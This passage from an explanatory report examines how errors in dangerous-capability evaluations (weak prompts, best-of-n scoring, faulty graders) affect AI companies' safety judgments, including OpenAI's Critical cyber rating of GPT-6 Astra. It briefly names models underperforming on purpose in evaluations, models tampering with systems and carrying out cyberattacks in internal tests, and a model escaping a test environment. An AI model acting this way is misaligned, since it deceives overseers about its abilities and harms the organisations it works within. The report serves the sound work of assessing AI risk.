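(On the memory-corruption tasks, every row except the first also used a more reliable crash detector.)

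Meta had reported 0.05 for buffer overflow, so the score rose twentyfold. Tools accounted for most of the gain. Extra attempts with Meta's prompt brought the score only to 0.20, all of it partial credit. The prompt did not mention that the model had to exploit a memory error. When the researchers added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's best score rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

The last column corrects an error that overstated GPT-4 Turbo's ability, whereas the benchmark's prompt had understated it. Some of the memory-corruption programs crashed whenever a certain function received a character that was not a letter or digit, which made them much easier than Meta had intended. Removing that shortcut cut the model's best score from 0.76 to 0.55.

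Meta's conclusion may still have been right. Glazunov and Brand also judged that models needed substantial progress before such tools could meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work. Meta was also describing language models in general, not justifying the release of a particular one. But a score of 0.05 was no evidence for its conclusion, because the same model could get full marks. A dangerous model might have scored nearly as low under Meta's prompt, and Glazunov and Brand warned that testers could overlook a breakthrough in this way.

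### One attempt or several

Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, based on single attempts. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

Repetition alone can produce a change of that size. If a model solves a task 15% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.85^{8} \approx 73\%$$

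Tests of this kind give partial credit, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows that 0.15 and 0.72 can both accurately describe the same model.

Whether a single-attempt or a best-of-eight score is better for judging risk depends on whether a user could recognise the good attempt. In machine learning and hacking, the user usually can. A machine learning researcher, for example, can run eight versions of a program and keep the one that performs best. An amateur with eight versions of a laboratory protocol may need weeks of work to tell which one is right, so the single-attempt score is closer to the real danger in that case. Human performance has to be scored the same way as the model's, because a threshold based on an expert's single attempt is too easy to reach for a model that gets eight.

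There is no sign that the recalculation changed a verdict. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached neither of the company's thresholds for machine-learning research. The test used only five tasks from RE-Bench, a research engineering benchmark, because Google DeepMind had dropped two that needed internet access, so one faulty grader could affect a fifth of the result.

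### Flawed coding tests in safety assessments

When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, it acknowledged that flawed evaluations can give a false understanding of what models can do, "misrepresenting safety cases and affecting research priorities". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable.

Companies had already used flawed benchmarks in such assessments. The Future of Life Institute lists six tests that OpenAI used to track whether GPT-5 could speed up AI research. They included 477 problems from SWE-bench Verified, whose faults mostly lower scores, and SWE-Lancer, which agents could pass without doing any work. Anthropic used the hardest SWE-bench Verified problems for a checkpoint on the way to its own AI research threshold.

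OpenAI did not name any safety judgment that the flaws had changed. Because the set included four other tests, marking a few correct bug fixes as failures probably did not determine the judgment about GPT-5. Errors are more likely to change a judgment when a company relies on one benchmark, or when all its tests share a fault, such as a token budget too small for long tasks.

### Do the companies' reports support their conclusions?

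A critic who reviewed the dangerous-capability reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2025 argued that the reports mostly fail to support the companies' claims of safety. The critic's main complaint was that a company would publish strong results and declare the model below the danger threshold without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on most of its biology tests. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not explain why it thought o3 had not reached that point. Google DeepMind shared results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not say what results would have changed its mind. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it thought might be dangerous, but that comparison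 does not show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

The critic's other complaint was that companies fail to bring out their models' full abilities. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic scored its Claude 3.6 Sonnet model at 0.21 and the newer 3.7 at 0.24, while METR had earlier scored the older model at 0.51. The gap between the two testers' scores for the older model was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. There may have been good reasons for the difference, but Anthropic did not give them.

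These examples are weaker evidence of how common the problem is, because the critic deliberately picked the worst ones. Too little was public for a systematic review. The critic also expected evaluation results to have little effect on companies' safeguards and release decisions, and so doubted that better tests would change much. If that is right, it helps explain why no company has publicly reversed a decision because of a corrected score.

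No company seems to have answered point by point, but several have since changed what they publish:

- OpenAI classed GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, it printed thresholds based on expert performance beside the biology scores.
- In its governance framework, OpenAI undertakes to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may stop holding.
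- Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, sets out its argument about misaligned models as eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A later section on limitations concedes that those capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

A reader can now dispute a particular claim instead of guessing at the reasoning. The companies have done less to meet the demand that they say in advance which result would change their minds. Anthropic moved away from this in October 2024, when it stopped relying on prespecified tests, arguing that they may miss new risks or be too cautious.

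There is a good case for defining thresholds in words rather than as test scores, since tests go out of date. For one earlier model, Anthropic had called a biology test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. But a developer can reinterpret a threshold written in words after seeing the results. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, clarified the AI research threshold in April and revised it in July, then announced in November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define in practice. Outsiders have no fixed score they can use to check whether the revisions made it easier or harder to reach.

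### The Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and explained why in *Path to Astra* (2026).

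A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's evidence began with Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have learned the answers in training because the flaws were already public, so OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on it and used two previously unreported flaws. In assessments led by human experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

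This evidence is much harder to undermine with a pipeline error than a single score. If OpenAI had discarded the original ExploitBench result, the newer version and the expert assessments would have remained. A working attack through an unknown flaw is also strong evidence, because the model cannot have memorised it and a tester can confirm it by running it. Glazunov and Brand had recommended testing models on finding flaws partly because a program can check the answer with certainty.

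An outside evaluation gave a more mixed picture. Irregular ran Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these results:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

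Irregular found that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both of OpenAI's conditions refer to hardened targets, so Irregular's assessment seems to conflict with OpenAI's.

Irregular's and OpenAI's findings can both be accurate. Irregular's browser attack worked with the browser's main protective barrier switched off, whereas the attack OpenAI describes got through that barrier. When two testers try to bring out the same ability and only one succeeds, the success is stronger evidence, because the other tester may have used a weaker set-up or different targets. It is less clear that OpenAI's published examples, one browser and one operating system, amount to "many" critical systems. It is also unclear how much the experts who led those assessments helped, which matters because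 the threshold rules out human intervention. The rating was partly a judgment about such questions, and fixing a grader would not have settled them. In December, AISI's network test further supported the rating, despite the setup error that gave the models a head start.

### Decisions that did change

Developers have publicly revised some risk judgments in 2026 for reasons other than corrected evaluation scores. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic raised one of its risk levels in August from "very low" to "low". The category covers harms such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems, and Anthropic cited cyberattacks that its models had carried out during internal tests.

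That month Anthropic also downgraded a verdict it had published in February. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on 133 million exchanges with contractors. The fault was in a safeguard, so the February verdict would have been wrong even if the capability tests had been perfect.

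The closest example of a rule changed by faulty evaluation dates from October 2024. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a gap between the models it had tested and a danger threshold. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk of seriously underestimating its models to be low and did not reclassify any.

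Anthropic did change the policy. It extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, to avoid rushed elicitation. It also dropped the sixfold figure for its safety margin, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set a precise one. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 required only that a model be "sufficiently far away" from a threshold.

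The lack of other cases is weak evidence that errors are harmless. Outsiders cannot audit the private tests behind most threshold decisions. Corrections also come late. OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, when GPT-5 and several later models were already in use. A company has little reason to reopen a decision about a model it has since replaced, especially if the correction would make that model look more dangerous.

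### What each remedy would catch

In 2025 researchers proposed a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, want a developer to state:

- which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out
- the exact model version tested, and which safeguards were active
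- how it tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how many runs it made
- how it checked the grader, including any comparison between an automatic grader and people
- what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, and whether it wrote this down beforehand
- how much time it had to interpret the results before release

If details could help someone build a weapon, the developer can give them to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement.

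Meta's tests would have looked weak under these rules, because readers could have seen that the model had one guess and no room to reason. OpenAI would have had to name the earlier checkpoint of o1 from the start. But McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. A developer that does not know its grader rejects correct answers can still honestly report everything the standard requires, as HAL could have done for CORE-Bench.

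Finding those errors requires the run logs. Outside evaluators who can read them may spot a correct answer marked wrong, an agent stopped by a memory limit, or a pass that came from copying. They are less able to catch an error in the statistics, such as the one that flattened METR's curves, unless they also have the analysis code. They also need the developer to confirm which version of the model produced the logs.

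A safety margin can protect against errors that nobody has found, provided they are small. Let $q$ be the reported score, $u$ the largest amount by which the evaluator thinks errors could have lowered it, and $T$ the danger threshold. The evaluator should rule out the capability only if

$$q + u < T$$

If the threshold is a score of 50%, a margin of 6 points would cover the effect that Anthropic found from memory limits on Terminal-Bench, and the evaluator could still rule out the capability in any model that scored below 44%. The corrections to CORE-Bench added 53 points, and a margin that large would leave no score low enough to rule anything out. Margins therefore suit grading errors and chance variation, but they cannot make up for a poor scaffold.

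The most cautious remedy is to act as if a model has crossed a threshold whenever the evaluator cannot show that it has not, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. The logic is a comparison of costs. If $H$ is the harm from leaving a dangerous model unprotected and $C$ is the cost of protections that turn out to be unnecessary, precaution is worthwhile when the chance of danger $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

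If the harm would be 20 times the cost of precautions, a 5% chance of danger is enough to justify them. In the earlier example, a low score on the good test left a 2% chance of danger, so the evaluator could reasonably go without precautions. The same score on the poor test left an 18% chance, which calls for them.

The precautions placed a considerable burden on work with Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It had also paused some training for two weeks, though it attributed that mainly to the Hugging Face break-in. A developer that applied such measures to every model would learn little from its tests, because the risk label would no longer distinguish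 models shown to be dangerous from those that might be. OpenAI kept this distinction by announcing a provisional finding first and a firm one later.

Precaution also works only if the evaluator realises that the result is uncertain. Meta's researchers saw low scores from every model they tested and had no obvious reason for doubt. The remedies therefore cover different faults:

| Fault | Reporting standard | Outsiders with run logs | Safety margin | Precaution when in doubt |
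|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak scaffold or too few attempts | Readers can see it | Often find it | Usually too small | Helps if someone suspects it |
| Grader rejects correct answers | Readers see only whether anyone checked | Can find it | Covers a few cases | Helps if someone suspects it |
| Tested version differs from released one | Readers can see it | Need the developer's records | Covers small differences | Helps if disclosed |
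| Mistake in the statistics | Rarely helps | Need the analysis code | Covers small mistakes | Rarely helps |
| Model underperforms on purpose | Rarely helps | Sometimes visible in its reasoning | Usually too small | Helps if someone suspects it |

### Legal and voluntary duties

Some of these practices now have a legal basis. OpenAI (2026) said its governance framework, introduced on 28 May, shows how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. In California the document serves as the company's required account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and in the EU it is the public summary of a fuller safety framework.

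*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the California and EU rules and for New York's RAISE Act. A developer's own promises are therefore a large part of what a regulator can hold it to. OpenAI promises "state-of-the-art evaluations" and commits to considering how robust its methods are. This would let a regulator ask how it had checked a grader. But OpenAI's description of its risk assessment sets no minimum accuracy for graders and does not commit it to correcting a published rating if a test proves faulty.

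OpenAI also has a process for reporting critical safety incidents to the authorities. A model escaping from a test environment might well count as one, but a wrong evaluation score probably would not, even if the company had relied on it in deciding to release a model.

Anthropic's commitments are voluntary and go further on outside scrutiny. Its July policy requires an external review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. The reviewers must understand how evaluations can mislead and must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete report and have 30 days to publish their comments, including any disagreement with its main claims. The policy promises them some time for follow-up questions but does not mention run logs, so the reviewers could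 criticise Anthropic's reasoning more easily than find a broken grader.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass it even if its tests marked correct answers wrong.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes a stricter rule, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally, that documentation would amount to a safety case like those for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration and is still writing the framework to put it into practice.
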